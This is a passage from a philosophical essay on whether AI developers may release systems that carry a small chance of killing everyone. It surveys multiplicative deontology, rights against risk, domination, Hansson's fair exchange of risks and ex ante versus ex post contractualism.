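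Lazar's views give reasons both to lower the factor and to raise it. If riskier killings are worse, a factor based on cases of certain killing is too high for a 1% risk. At a factor of 50, the system would have to save four billion people instead of eight billion. But Lazar also suggests that people should be more averse to risk when the worst outcome is very bad, and the death of everyone is about as bad as an outcome can be.

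An absolutist can use a similar calculation by limiting how much good results can count. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives is worth at most 100, no matter how many are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. Killing an innocent person for certain is then never permissible, but taking a risk of up to 10% of doing so can be. If we extend the example to AI and let the killings add up, killing eight billion people counts as −8 trillion, and no benefit could justify a chance of it above one in 80 billion. That would rule out building advanced AI on almost any estimate of the danger. A drawback of capping the value of saving lives is that someone who had already saved a great many people would have almost no reason to save more.

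Multiplying also causes trouble for deontologists who think that no number of trivial benefits can outweigh a death. Lazar gives the example of a choice between treating a person who might die and treating many people who might get headaches. If the person would certainly die untreated, the headaches count for nothing. But if he might survive, the headaches count in the outcomes where he does, and enough of them can outweigh the risk to his life. Similarly, an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone has a 99% chance of killing no one, and in those outcomes the time it saves office workers would count in its favour. Lazar thinks deontologists can block this result, but only with a more complicated theory.

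### Tenenbaum's objections

Tenenbaum agrees that probability matters. A driver is taking food to a town struck by famine, and the only quick route crosses farmland where children play out of sight. It would be wrong to take that route when children are likely to be there, and wrong not to take it during the harvest, when they are almost certainly elsewhere. But this shows only that a higher chance of killing never makes an act easier to justify, not that the act's wrongness is a fixed weight multiplied by the probability of killing.

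Tenenbaum sees no reason for a deontologist to think that the ban weakens in proportion to the probability. Multiplying by the probability makes sense for someone who is trying to maximize something, as an investor is. A deontologist who thinks that lying is wrong because it is disrespectful is not trying to minimize disrespect in the world. Tenenbaum asks why an act that might turn out to be a lie should be disrespectful at all, let alone in proportion to the chance that it is one.

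In the case of killing, Lazar holds that Allie's disrespect for Bruce grows in rough proportion to the risk she takes. But he is firmly committed only to the claim that a bigger risk is more disrespectful, which Tenenbaum could accept. To get from that claim to exact proportionality, Lazar still needs his argument that anything else belongs in the weights. Tenenbaum grants that someone ingenious enough could find weights to match almost any set of moral judgements, but he thinks that the more complicated the weights become, the less likely they are to explain why the acts are wrong.

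His other objection is that the model is too precise. Suppose a man can stop an attacker only by shooting, but a bystander is running towards the line of fire and the bullet would very probably hit her. He may not shoot. Aiming a millimetre further away from her would reduce the risk slightly, and it seems absurd that this could make the shot permissible. Yet if the model forbids the shot when the risk is high and permits it when the risk is low, some tiny change must make the difference. Tenenbaum admits that it is difficult to explain, on his own view, how a series of tiny changes can lead to a permissible shot when no single change makes it permissible. Still, his objection is a good reason not to read the table above too precisely. If a developer revised its estimate of catastrophe from 1.01% to 0.99%, that would not make a forbidden release permissible.

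In a brief response to Tenenbaum, Lazar says only that it is reasonable to rely on probabilities because people use them so widely in science and everyday life. He does not try to show that theories without probabilities fail.

### Endangering as a different act

Tenenbaum's alternative is that constraints apply to what a person intentionally does, and what she can do intentionally depends on what she knows. Suppose a man remembers promising to do something for his wife but has forgotten what it was, and buying yogurt is slightly more likely than anything else to be what he promised. On a simple multiplicative view, he should buy yogurt because that gives him the best chance of keeping the promise. Tenenbaum thinks the man has no such duty. He should find out what he promised if he can. If he can't, he can no longer intentionally keep the promise, although he may owe his wife an apology.

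Risky acts work the same way. Someone who doesn't know whether her act will kill is doing a different kind of act, such as endangering a person, rather than a fraction of a killing. That kind of act has its own rules. Tenenbaum gives three rules as an example: one may not kill, one may endanger a life only to secure a very significant good, and one may impose trivial risks for the sake of small goods. These rules permit a high-speed chase to stop a murderer, but not one to make another driver apologize for bad manners.

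Whether an act endangers someone depends on more than the probability of harm. Tenenbaum says he is such a poor shot that a passenger in his car might be more likely to die than a person he fired at from ten metres away. Even so, only the shooting counts as endangering someone. Tenenbaum suspects this is partly because driving is essential to so much of what people do.

This approach can therefore condemn recklessness. The man who plays his game with the revolver endangers the sleeping stranger for no significant good. A developer that foresees a 1% chance of killing everyone doesn't know that it will kill anyone, so it doesn't break the rule against killing, but it is hard to deny that it endangers people. The developer will reply that curing diseases is a very significant good, and Tenenbaum's example of a rule doesn't settle whether that is good enough when everyone is in danger. Tenenbaum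 could add a stricter rule for acts that endanger everyone. But if that rule allowed exceptions, he would have to say how much good could justify how much risk, which is difficult without something like Lazar's calculation.

The emphasis on knowledge does place demands on developers. Tenenbaum imagines a llama owner who charges children to pet the animal and knows that it does not spit. The owner then hears that the next child is so allergic to llama saliva that it would leave her in agony for life. Tenenbaum thinks that the owner can no longer claim to know that the llama won't spit, even though his evidence about the llama has not changed. By this reasoning, evidence good enough to call an ordinary product safe might not be good enough when a mistake could kill everyone. Tenenbaum also holds that a person who is unsure whether an act would break a rule must find out before acting if she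 can, so a developer should test its system before releasing it.

Lazar and Tenenbaum differ most over tiny chances of enormous disasters. Tenenbaum describes a driver who will release a virus if he goes out to buy running shoes. The virus is almost certain to kill exactly one person, but nobody can tell who, so each person's risk is about one in seven billion. Tenenbaum says the driver must stay at home. If the trip instead had a one-in-seven-billion chance of killing everyone, each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would be the same, so a simple multiplicative model would forbid this trip too. Tenenbaum, however, could treat it as a trivial risk. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the disagreement matters much less, because nobody could call that risk trivial.

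Tenenbaum's argument about series of risky acts supports the conclusion that a policy of releasing models can be wrong even if each release would be permissible alone. He imagines an office worker who sometimes brings his dog to work, although an unknown colleague has a severe allergy. The dog could harm her only in the very unlikely event that they were stuck together in a broken lift. The man then becomes the lift operator. Each ride is as safe as before, but bringing the dog every day now puts the colleague in real danger. He may still bring it once in a while. Tenenbaum takes this to show that adopting a policy is itself an act, and that someone who knows he is following one cannot excuse himself by considering each ride separately.

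### Harm that nobody intends

The doctrine of double effect partly supports the idea that the constraint against an AI developer's actions is weaker because the developer does not want anyone to die. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one of the doctrine's traditional conditions is that the act itself be good or neutral.

Whether a developer's act meets this condition depends on how we describe the act. Training a computer program sounds harmless, but if Tenenbaum is right that endangering people is a distinct kind of act with its own rules, the developer cannot leave the danger out of the description.

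The good must also be in proportion to the harm. The multiplicative model can apply this condition to risk by comparing the good with the expected harm. It can also treat side effects more leniently by using a smaller factor for unintended killing. If the factor were 100 for killing someone as a means and 10 for killing someone as a side effect, the ceiling on the risk of catastrophe would rise from 1% to 10%.

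However, the factor cannot reasonably fall below 1, since a harm greater than the good is disproportionate. So even if the lack of intent removed the constraint, a 1% chance of killing everyone would still need a benefit worth more than 80 million lives. And the lack of intent may not remove the constraint. Tenenbaum holds that someone who knowingly kills breaks the rule against killing even if she only foresees the death. Allie doesn't intend to kill Bruce either, and Lazar thinks her indifference to whether he dies is disrespectful enough for the constraint to apply.

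Because the doctrine requires people to try to reduce the harm they cause, it also limits which benefits a developer may count. Suppose that a company could halve a 1% risk of catastrophe by delaying a release, preventing 40 million expected deaths. Even with a factor of only 10, the company could justify going ahead at once only if waiting would lead to more than 400 million deaths. It cannot count benefits that it would still achieve after the delay, because they give it no reason to take the extra risk.

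## The view that people have a right not to be put at risk

Lazar and Tenenbaum mostly ask what a person who imposes a risk may do, while other philosophers start from the person who bears it. When the man with the revolver pulls the trigger on an empty chamber, the sleeping stranger comes to no harm and never finds out. Many people still think the man has wronged him. If the stranger did find out, he would have a grievance that his neighbours would not share.

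McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, explains this with the Risk Thesis, which says that people have a right that others not impose risks of harm on them. He uses "infringe a right" to mean acting against it, with or without a good enough reason. His main argument is that the Risk Thesis explains several things. A researcher may expose someone to dangerous radiation if she consents, but normally not otherwise. A bystander may use proportionate force to stop the man with the revolver, and a court may punish him even if the gun didn't fire. Nobody may use force to stop a person from being rude, although rudeness is often wrong. McCarthy suggests that defensive force is a proper response only to people who are wrongly infringing someone's rights. If so, the game with the revolver must infringe a right, and since the stranger is unhurt, the obvious candidate is a right against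 risk.

If people have this right, a company that releases a dangerous AI system infringes the right of everyone alive at the time, whether or not the system later harms anyone. People could object on their own behalf without waiting to see whether they survive.

### Whether a risk is itself a harm

One way to defend the right is to show that being at risk is itself bad for a person, so that the ordinary right against harm covers it. The legal philosopher Claire Finkelstein argued in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in avoiding exposure to danger, so someone who loses some of her safety is worse off even if the danger passes. This view has some appeal. A woman whose house stands below a dam with a 10% chance of failing has worse prospects than her neighbour up the hill, and she would pay to change places.

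The difficulty is that people seem to want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury and death, and if neither happens, it is unclear what they have lost. Similarly, a commuter wants her bus to be on time so that she gets to work. If the bus is late but a friend gives her a lift, the delay leaves her no worse off. Fear and sleepless nights are real losses, but the sleeping stranger has neither. Finkelstein could reply that people have to plan their lives around what they can know, and that the chance of death matters to any sensible plan. That is true, but it doesn't show that a risk makes someone's life go worse if the harm never happens.

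John Oberdiek, another legal philosopher, thinks a person put at risk loses autonomy, which requires an adequate range of acceptable options. He compares imposing a risk with laying traps where someone might walk. Even if she never steps on one, she has lost the option of crossing the ground safely, whether or not she knows it. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss each other's work, objects that risk limits a person's options only metaphorically. A real trap blocks a path even if nobody takes it, but an empty chamber never blocked any of the stranger's options. Rowe, in *Can a Risk of Harm Itself Be a Harm?*, also argues against Oberdiek that a risk does no harm in itself if it only reflects what someone doesn't know.

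Much of the uncertainty about AI may be of this kind. Once a company has trained a system, whether the system has dangerous goals may already be settled, even though nobody can tell. If it has none, these critics would say that releasing it took nothing from anyone. If it does have them, Oberdiek's comparison understates the problem, because a walker who learns about the traps can go round them, but nobody can avoid a system that would kill everyone.

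### The power to impose risk

In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) look instead at the relation between those who impose a risk and those who bear it. One of their cases comes from Chandler, Arizona, where in 2018 some residents slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His father said he did not want to be the company's "real-world mistake", and his wife added that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test.

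Maheshwari and Nyholm describe this as domination, an idea they take from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. One person dominates another if he can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. In the usual example, a slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind at any time. In Chandler, companies had moved their tests from states with stricter rules, and the residents had no part in the decision. Their safety depended on what the companies chose to do. This complaint is about the company's power, so no one has to show that a near miss made the boy's life worse.

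Much of this applies to AI developers too. Domination is worse when it is hard to leave. A swimmer with a careless coach can find another coach, and a resident of Chandler could at least move away, but nobody can move away from a catastrophe. How far a developer can act at will and with impunity depends on the law. The threat of punishment would normally provide a check, but if everyone were dead, nobody would be left to punish or be punished, so any effective check would have to come before the release.

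Maheshwari and Nyholm suggest giving people at risk a role in the decision. That would reduce the domination but not necessarily the danger. If an elected government, after a long public debate, licensed a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone, the company would no longer be acting at will, but everyone would be in as much danger as before. The theory also barely covers children, because Pettit's account concerns relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this and say that other principles explain why it is wrong to impose reckless risks on babies or animals.

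They are less clear about benefits. They say that a risk that creates a relation of domination is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. But they also say that the benefits of driving a car or playing frisbee in a park often outweigh the objection, though both endanger people without asking them. A developer will say the same about AI. They answer that the boy's father might benefit from self-driving cars one day and still have an objection to the tests. This is plausible, but it leaves open how great a benefit would be enough to outweigh the objection. Domination is a good reason to object to how AI companies make their decisions, but it does not settle how much risk is too much.

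### The view that only harm wrongs anyone

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, who did much to start this debate, was sceptical of a right against risk. In *Imposing Risks* (1983) she imagines turning on her stove and accidentally causing her neighbour's death. She claims that it was permissible to turn on the stove and that she ought not to have caused the death. Critics doubt that both can be true, since turning on the stove was how she caused it. But the example suggests that the neighbour's right was a right not to be killed, and whether that right is infringed depends on what actually happens. McCarthy notes that Thomson did not endorse the view that only actual consequences matter, though she found it hard to see what was wrong with it. She later rejected the Risk Thesis, partly because it would count even trivial risks as infringements.

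The law of negligence offers some support for this position. The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky argue in *Unrealized Torts* (2002) that negligence law imposes duties to take care not to injure people, not duties to avoid creating risks of injury. On their view, someone who has breathed in toxic dust but hasn't fallen ill cannot claim that the risk of illness is itself an injury. McCarthy admits that when one person owes another compensation, the first has almost always harmed the second. This is what we would expect if only harm wrongs people. That view would also explain why people don't apologize to their neighbours for using a toaster, even though doing so carries a small risk of fire.

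Someone who holds this view can still take risk into account. A high chance of killing is strong evidence that an act will wrong somebody, and a decent person who has that evidence doesn't go ahead. The man with the revolver is reckless, and a bystander is permitted to stop him because he might be about to kill. His act is wrong whether or not the gun fires, but it wrongs the stranger only if the gun does fire.

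This has an odd result for AI. Suppose a company releases a system that it believes has a 10% chance of killing everyone. The company has wronged everyone if the system kills them and nobody if it proves safe, so it will never face a living person whom it has wronged.

The objection that nobody would be left to complain after a catastrophe is weak. A murderer who leaves no witnesses or grieving relatives still wrongs his victim. But a catastrophe would remove every remedy, since nobody could punish the company or receive an apology. That is a strong reason to prevent the wrong beforehand, and even someone who thinks people are wronged only when they are harmed can accept it.

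It is harder to believe that the company wrongs nobody if the system proves safe. People would learn that it had gambled with their lives and their children's, and many would think it owed them an explanation. If only harm wrongs people, they can call the company reckless, but only as they might condemn someone who endangered strangers long before they were born. This seems to leave out that the company gambled with their own lives. Someone who holds that only harm wrongs people can't reply that what they resent is the company's contempt for them, because showing contempt for someone is also a way of wronging her.

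The odd result is therefore some evidence that a risk can wrong people who escape it, though the example of the stranger and the revolver already provides the same evidence. AI adds a practical problem. Most dangerous activities leave some people injured and others able to speak for them, so even a society that recognized only complaints about harm could hold reckless people to account. With a risk of killing everyone at once, either no one is harmed or no one is left to complain. This shows that a right against risk would be useful, but it doesn't prove that people have one.

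### The paralysis objection

A right against every risk brings back the problem of paralysis. Fried, in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, makes this objection to philosophers who want to limit risk without adding up different people's gains and losses. She sets aside crimes such as the game with the revolver, because banning them sacrifices no benefits worth counting. The hard cases are useful activities that sometimes injure people by accident. Any rule about these activities either restricts what people are free to do or exposes others to harm. Fried concludes that a principle that refuses to trade freedom against safety would forbid all action, and that under any workable principle, small benefits to many people can justify a risk of serious harm to one.

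Some philosophers try to avoid this trade-off by saying that imposing a risk is wrong because it shows a lack of respect. Fried suspects that this respect will turn out to be a qualified duty not to harm people, which raises the same problem again. Maheshwari and Nyholm's discussion of frisbee supports her suspicion, since they too end up weighing the players' benefits against the risk to others. Developing AI is one of the hard cases because it is useful, so comparing it with Russian roulette is not enough to condemn it.

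In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill extend the objection to the distant effects of everyday acts. Driving to the shops delays other drivers by a few seconds, which can change when people conceive children and therefore which children they have. Those children affect others in turn, so over the centuries the trip will probably cause many deaths and prevent about as many. If doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, the deaths caused count for more than the deaths prevented, and it seems that one should do as little as possible. They think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a demanding duty to benefit the far future.

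Defenders of a right against risk can reply more simply that nobody can tell whom the distant effects of a shopping trip will kill and whom they will save, so for any given person the two chances roughly cancel. The trip does not make her death more likely overall, so a right against increased risk need not forbid it. But this reply does not address the direct risk to pedestrians on the way, and it does not excuse an AI developer unless its system reduces other dangers by as much as it adds.

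One could permit the drive by limiting the right to high risks. McCarthy imagines a man who wants to get rid of a noxious chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he tips it into a pond, his neighbour will face a one-in-100,000 chance of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a one-in-a-million chance. If the right covers only risks above a threshold between these two figures, he infringes his neighbour's right by using the pond but nobody's by using the river. Yet if the million risks are independent, there is about a 63% chance that the chemical in the river will kill someone. Such a threshold would also permit an AI release with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, even though the expected number of deaths is 8,000.

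McCarthy therefore keeps the right against all risks but denies that it is absolute. For example, someone who suddenly needs a drug to survive may take some from a neighbour who is away on holiday, even though the neighbour owns it. The more an infringement burdens the right's holder, the more good it must do to be justified. McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability. Pleasure is enough to justify the risk of a Sunday drive. Speeding needs a more serious reason, such as getting an injured person to hospital, and exposing someone to a very high level of radiation may be impossible to justify.

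This is close to the multiplicative model, but McCarthy assigns the burdens to individuals, each of whom has a right. He suggests that many people's rights combine into a stronger constraint, as in the river case, but admits that it is unclear how. A developer that imposed a 1% risk of catastrophe would infringe eight billion rights at once and expose each person to a thousand times the risk that the man imposes on his neighbour by using the pond.

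Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, objects that McCarthy's view makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbours' rights, then wanting toast must be enough to justify infringing them. Most people think nobody may infringe another person's rights for a small pleasure.

Smith also thinks that McCarthy cannot explain what is wrong with a very safe game of Russian roulette. Imagine 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, one of which holds a single bullet. A man picks one at random, aims it at a sleeper and pulls the trigger. The chance that he kills is one in 600,000, and with more guns it could be lower than the risk from making toast, but it would still be wrong to do it for fun. McCarthy's explanation is that the player intends to impose a risk and the person making toast doesn't. Smith replies with the case of a man whose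 toaster is broken and who plays the same game because someone has offered him toast in return. He wants only the toast, but his conduct is hardly better. If Smith is right, an AI developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it doesn't aim to impose the risk.

Smith's own solution is to distinguish how probable a harm is from how abnormal it would be. If a working toaster burned down the house next door, people would look for an explanation, because something must have gone wrong. If the one loaded revolver fired, bad luck would be explanation enough. A right against risks of the second kind would forbid even the safest game of Russian roulette but still permit using a toaster. It is unclear which kind of risk AI poses. If Häggström is right that a highly capable system may well form dangerous goals unless its makers succeed in aligning it, a catastrophe would need no special explanation,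 and the right might apply however low the probability. If a catastrophe would require several well-tested safeguards to fail, it would be more like the toaster fire.

### A fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that multiplying probabilities by the value of outcomes does not capture everything that matters about risk. He begins with a right not to be put at risk and asks when others may override it. According to Maheshwari and Nyholm, he answers that people may put someone at risk if and only if doing so is part of a social system of risk-taking that benefits her. Driving is the standard example. Each driver endangers the others and accepts a similar danger from them, and in return everyone can travel. A drunk driver imposes more risk than this exchange allows.

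This is a better reply to the paralysis objection than a fixed limit on risk. It permits driving and making toast, because people on the whole gain from living in a society where others may do these things. It also gives the right some force, because the person put at risk has to gain, not just other people.

Richard Endörfer takes up a harder case, climate change, in *Human Rights Against Climate Risks and the Problem of Paralysis* (2025). Heating a house very slightly raises the risks that a warmer climate poses to others, so a human right against climate risks might seem to forbid it. A defender of the right could respond with Hansson's test. Two households that heat their homes in similar climates impose about the same risk on each other. But a subsistence farmer on a flood plain may lose everything despite emitting very little, so he can object to the heaviest emitters without having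 to object to everyone who lights a stove.

AI development is even more one-sided. A few companies impose the risk, eight billion people bear it, and almost none of them could impose a comparable risk in return. In 1972 the legal scholar George Fletcher distinguished the risks that drivers impose on each other from the risk that a pilot imposes on the people in the houses below, who do not endanger him to the same degree. An AI developer is like the pilot. Its staff would die in a catastrophe too, but the pilot would also die in a crash, and the danger to him gives the people below nothing in exchange.

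Rival developers endanger each other, but that gives them no right to endanger everyone else, just as two drunk drivers who agree to race down a street have no right to endanger pedestrians. People who pay for AI products play some part in the system, since their money helps fund the next model, but people who have never used a computer face the same risk.

Hansson's test does not require everyone to impose risks, however. A pedestrian who never drives can still benefit from ambulances and deliveries, and a developer could argue that AI will benefit everyone similarly. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination, and avoiding it would require outside control over the companies. The benefits would also have to be large for each person. A 1% chance of immediate death shortens the life of a child with 75 years left by about 274 days on average, almost twice the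 loss for someone with 40 years left. An old man with a disease that AI might soon cure could find the risk worth taking, while the child might do better to wait for a safer AI system that would bring most of the benefits later.

Hansson's test applies to a system of risk-taking, so it also makes sense to judge a series of releases together. Thirty-five releases, each with a 2% chance of killing the child, have a combined 51% chance of killing her, and even very large benefits could hardly make that series work to her advantage.

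## The view that risk must be justifiable to each person

Contractualism is the view that an act is permissible only if one can justify it to each person affected, taken one at a time. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon set out its best-known version in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Contractualists compare different people's objections, so they can sometimes permit a risk that does not benefit everyone, whereas Hansson would let people impose a risk only as part of a system that benefits whoever bears it.

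Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To reject a principle, a person needs a complaint, which is an objection based on what the principle does to her. She cannot object that it harms many people or destroys something of impersonal value, as Suikkanen (2019) explains in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*. Rejecting a principle is also unreasonable if every alternative would burden someone else much more. The usual method is therefore to find the strongest individual complaint against each option and choose the option whose strongest complaint is weakest.

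In one of Scanlon's examples, Jones has had an accident in a television transmitter room and is suffering agonizing electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. If enough people are watching, a consequentialist may have to leave him there. A contractualist compares Jones's pain with the annoyance of one viewer at a time, and rescues him no matter how many people are watching. Contractualists of this kind reject aggregation, the practice of adding up different people's gains or losses to outweigh one person's claim.

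Contractualists disagree about how to judge risk. Suppose a new road will kill one of the million people who use it, and nobody knows which. Ex ante contractualists judge the road by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, so the strongest complaint is about a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ex post contractualists judge it by how people actually fare in the possible outcomes, so the strongest complaint is that of someone who dies. Scanlon first took the ex post view and later endorsed the ex ante view.

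### A million children and three vaccines

In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) gives the main argument for judging by prospects. In his example, a virus will kill a million young children unless the authorities produce a vaccine, and they can produce only one.

| Vaccine | What it does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg | None |
| 2 | Gives each child an independent 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | About 1,000 |
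| 3 | Saves 999,000 children in full health but cannot work for 1,000 whose names the authorities know | Exactly 1,000 |

On the ex ante view, someone who faces a 0.1% chance of death has a weaker complaint than someone who will have a paralysed leg, who in turn has a weaker complaint than someone who is certain to die. The authorities should therefore prefer Vaccine 2 to Vaccine 1, and Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 3. On the ex post view, Vaccine 1 is best, because some child will almost certainly die under Vaccine 2.

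Frick asks us to start with a single child. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, supposes that for Ann, one such child, a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8 and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 then gives her 8 for certain, while Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. A guardian who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The guardians of the other 999,999 children would choose it for the same reason, so it is hard to see why the authorities should choose anything else. If Ann dies, the authorities can still tell her parents that they did what was best for her, given what anyone knew.

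They could not say this to the parents of the thousand named children under Vaccine 3. Frick thinks the ex post view wrongly treats knowing that someone will die the same as knowing who will die.

James (2012), in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, also prefers the ex ante view. He presents the choice as a dilemma. Letting people object on the basis of actual outcomes makes it hard to justify the risks that most public policies create, but limiting them to objections based on prospects may make contractualism amount to cost-benefit analysis. James thinks the second danger is avoidable because people can still object to a risk that someone could reduce without undue burden, even if the policy improves everyone's prospects. For example, an employer must make a dangerous job safer if the cost is reasonable, even if the workers are already better off with that job than with none.

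Ex ante contractualism also differs from cost-benefit analysis in how it treats named victims. An official who only adds up costs and benefits would see little reason to prefer Vaccine 2 or Vaccine 3, since about a thousand children die either way. An ex ante contractualist considers each child's real prospects, so the thousand named children keep their full complaints.

James also ties a person's duties to what she can know and control. The chance of killing someone on one trip to the shops may be too small for a driver to consider, but a regulator who sets the rules for thousands of such trips has to consider it.

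### When nobody knows who the victims are

Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on whether we know who the victims will be. Suppose the authorities have tested every child and found exactly 1,000 for whom Vaccine 3 cannot work, but a computer failure destroys the list. Each child now has a 0.1% chance of having been on it, the same as the chance of death under Vaccine 2. In a similar case, where a test could identify the children but would be very expensive, Frick thinks the authorities may use Vaccine 3. Rüger finds it strange that losing the list could make it permissible to leave the same children to die, and that recovering it could make this wrong again.

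In his second case, which sharpens the objection, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and will kill them all unless you choose one of two options. He can shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the hostage inside. Or he can shoot at the other 25, whose heavy glass will stop the bullets but shatter and disfigure the hostages, leaving each with a life worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires you to spare her, because death is far worse than disfigurement.

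Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box, and their prospects are as follows.

- If the villain shoots at the ordinary box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62.
- If he shoots at the other boxes, each can expect 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5, or about 9.52.

On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. The answer also depends on the number of hostages. With 20 instead of 26, the averages would be 9.5 and 9.525, and you would have to spare the person in the ordinary box. Yet she and each of the others lose exactly as much in both versions. Rüger concludes that the ex ante view allows many small harms to outweigh one person's death, which is what contractualism was supposed to prevent.

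Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating". With more boxes, each hostage is less likely to be in the fatal one, so the gamble is better for each of them. If asked, all 26 would want you to take it. This is a good reply as long as nobody knows more than the hostages do. But you know that one of them would change her mind if she could see which box she was in, and it is unclear why her ignorance should count against her.

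An earlier example, from the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, raises the same difficulty. A hundred labourers are about to work a field that contains one mine. Only you can clear it, but you will catch pneumonia if you do. If you don't, the mine will injure one labourer ten times as badly as pneumonia would hurt you. Since each labourer has a 1% chance of hitting it, each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and the ex ante view seems to let you leave the mine in place. James answers that this is a case of easy rescue. Each labourer faces a substantial risk, you face a mild illness, and the duty to help people in serious danger does not weaken in exact proportion to the odds. This answer gives the right verdict, but it makes an exception to the method of discounting each complaint by the probability of harm.

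These objections have much less force when the risk comes from an AI system that might kill everyone. This risk is correlated, meaning that it harms either everyone exposed or no one. Rüger's cases depend on a conflict that full information would reveal between the people who would lose and those who would gain. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, full information would show either that releasing the system was bad for everyone or that it would not cause a catastrophe, so it would not identify a separate group of victims.

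Scanlon originally rejected the ex ante view for a different reason. Suppose a rule selects a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments. Everyone might accept the rule in advance, since each person is likely to gain from the research and unlikely to be selected. But it seems plainly wrong to experiment on people who refuse. Frick responds with a "decomposition test", which requires each voluntary act under a rule to be justifiable to everyone at the time. Selecting names might pass the test, but strapping down an unwilling person would not. James instead holds that the objection gets its force from people's interest in controlling their own bodies, which a low probability of selection does little to address.

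Frick's test would also limit how an AI developer can justify releasing a model. If everyone stood to gain when training began, but tests then showed that the model was much more dangerous than expected, the developer could not justify the release by saying that the project was a good bet at the start.

### Judging by outcomes

Ex post contractualists avoid these problems, because a person who dies has the same complaint whether or not anyone could have identified her in advance. But they face a form of the paralysis problem. Flying, building bridges and raising speed limits all kill people, and a victim loses far more than any one traveller gains from a quicker journey, so the victim's complaint seems to rule out all three activities.

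Scanlon suggested that people may go ahead if they take reasonable precautions, but this does not explain why someone who dies anyway has a weaker complaint than a passenger who has to take the train. Another reply, which Suikkanen attributes to Sune Holm among others, is that useful activities also save lives. Without roads, ambulances could not reach their patients, so a ban on roads would leave some people with complaints as strong as those of crash victims. This reply works well for roads and hospitals but is less convincing for holiday flights.

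Suikkanen tries to combine the two views. He keeps the ex post perspective but lets people complain about both the harm they suffer and the risk they lived under. Under Vaccine 1, a boy called Ben is certain to end up with a paralysed leg. Under Vaccine 2, a boy called Stephen dies, though his chance of dying was only 0.1%. If complaints about risk are strong enough, Ben's two complaints together outweigh Stephen's, and the authorities may choose Vaccine 2.

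Suikkanen does not say how strong complaints about risk are. He argues that some version of his theory will produce the right verdicts, whatever they turn out to be. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but it means we can't use the theory to work out which verdicts are right. The theory also seems to count the harm to Ben's leg twice, once for the harm itself and once for its certainty.

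Rüger would revise the ex post view differently, by considering how likely the bad outcomes are. He illustrates this with another case from Frick. A mining company can either rescue Jones, who is trapped and will otherwise die, or spend the same money on making the mine safer for 100 other workers, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. On average, the safety work would save two lives. Frick thought the ex post view would abandon Jones, because two workers who die would each have a complaint as strong as his, and Scanlon allows numbers to break ties. Rüger replies that the average is misleading, since the safety work has only about a 60% chance of saving two or more people. An ex post contractualist may give weight to that uncertainty and rescue Jones. Rüger compares this approach to accounts by Michael Otsuka and Joe Horton.

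### From one certain death to a chance of killing everyone

Ex post contractualists who take likelihoods into account have to say how. In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer (2021) shows why this is difficult by adding a fourth case to three from Otsuka. A comet carrying a deadly disease is heading for the United States, and the government has two ways to stop it. One would cause Bob Johnson, a resident of Florida, to lose his leg. The other would endanger the forty million people of California, and the cases differ only in how those people are endangered.

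| Case | How the danger works | Chance that anyone dies | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | A dust cloud kills the one Californian with a certain genetic weakness | 100% | 1 |
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel picks one Californian at random | 100% | 1 |
| Guns | Forty million guns each have an independent one-in-forty-million chance of firing at one person | 63% | 1 |
| Gas | A gas has a one-in-forty-million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian | One in forty million | 1 |

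As far as anyone knows, each Californian has a one-in-forty-million chance of death in all four cases. Frick's version of the ex ante view therefore implies that we should save Bob's leg in each case. Otsuka thinks this is wrong in Dust and Wheel, where somebody is certain to die.

Steuwer agrees with Otsuka about Dust but not about Wheel. In Dust, one particular person is already certain to die if the government releases the dust, and we can refer to that person as "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" even without knowing their name. In Wheel, no particular person is already certain to die, and every Californian has an excellent chance of surviving. Steuwer therefore proposes that contractualists discount a complaint only when the outcome is really open, and not when people are merely ignorant of it.

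Steuwer supports this with a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, where only one pilot in four survived. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots would have flown with extra bombs and too little fuel to return, while the other half stayed safe. This would have doubled the number of survivors, but the plan was rejected. Steuwer thinks this was because it would have doomed particular men to die.

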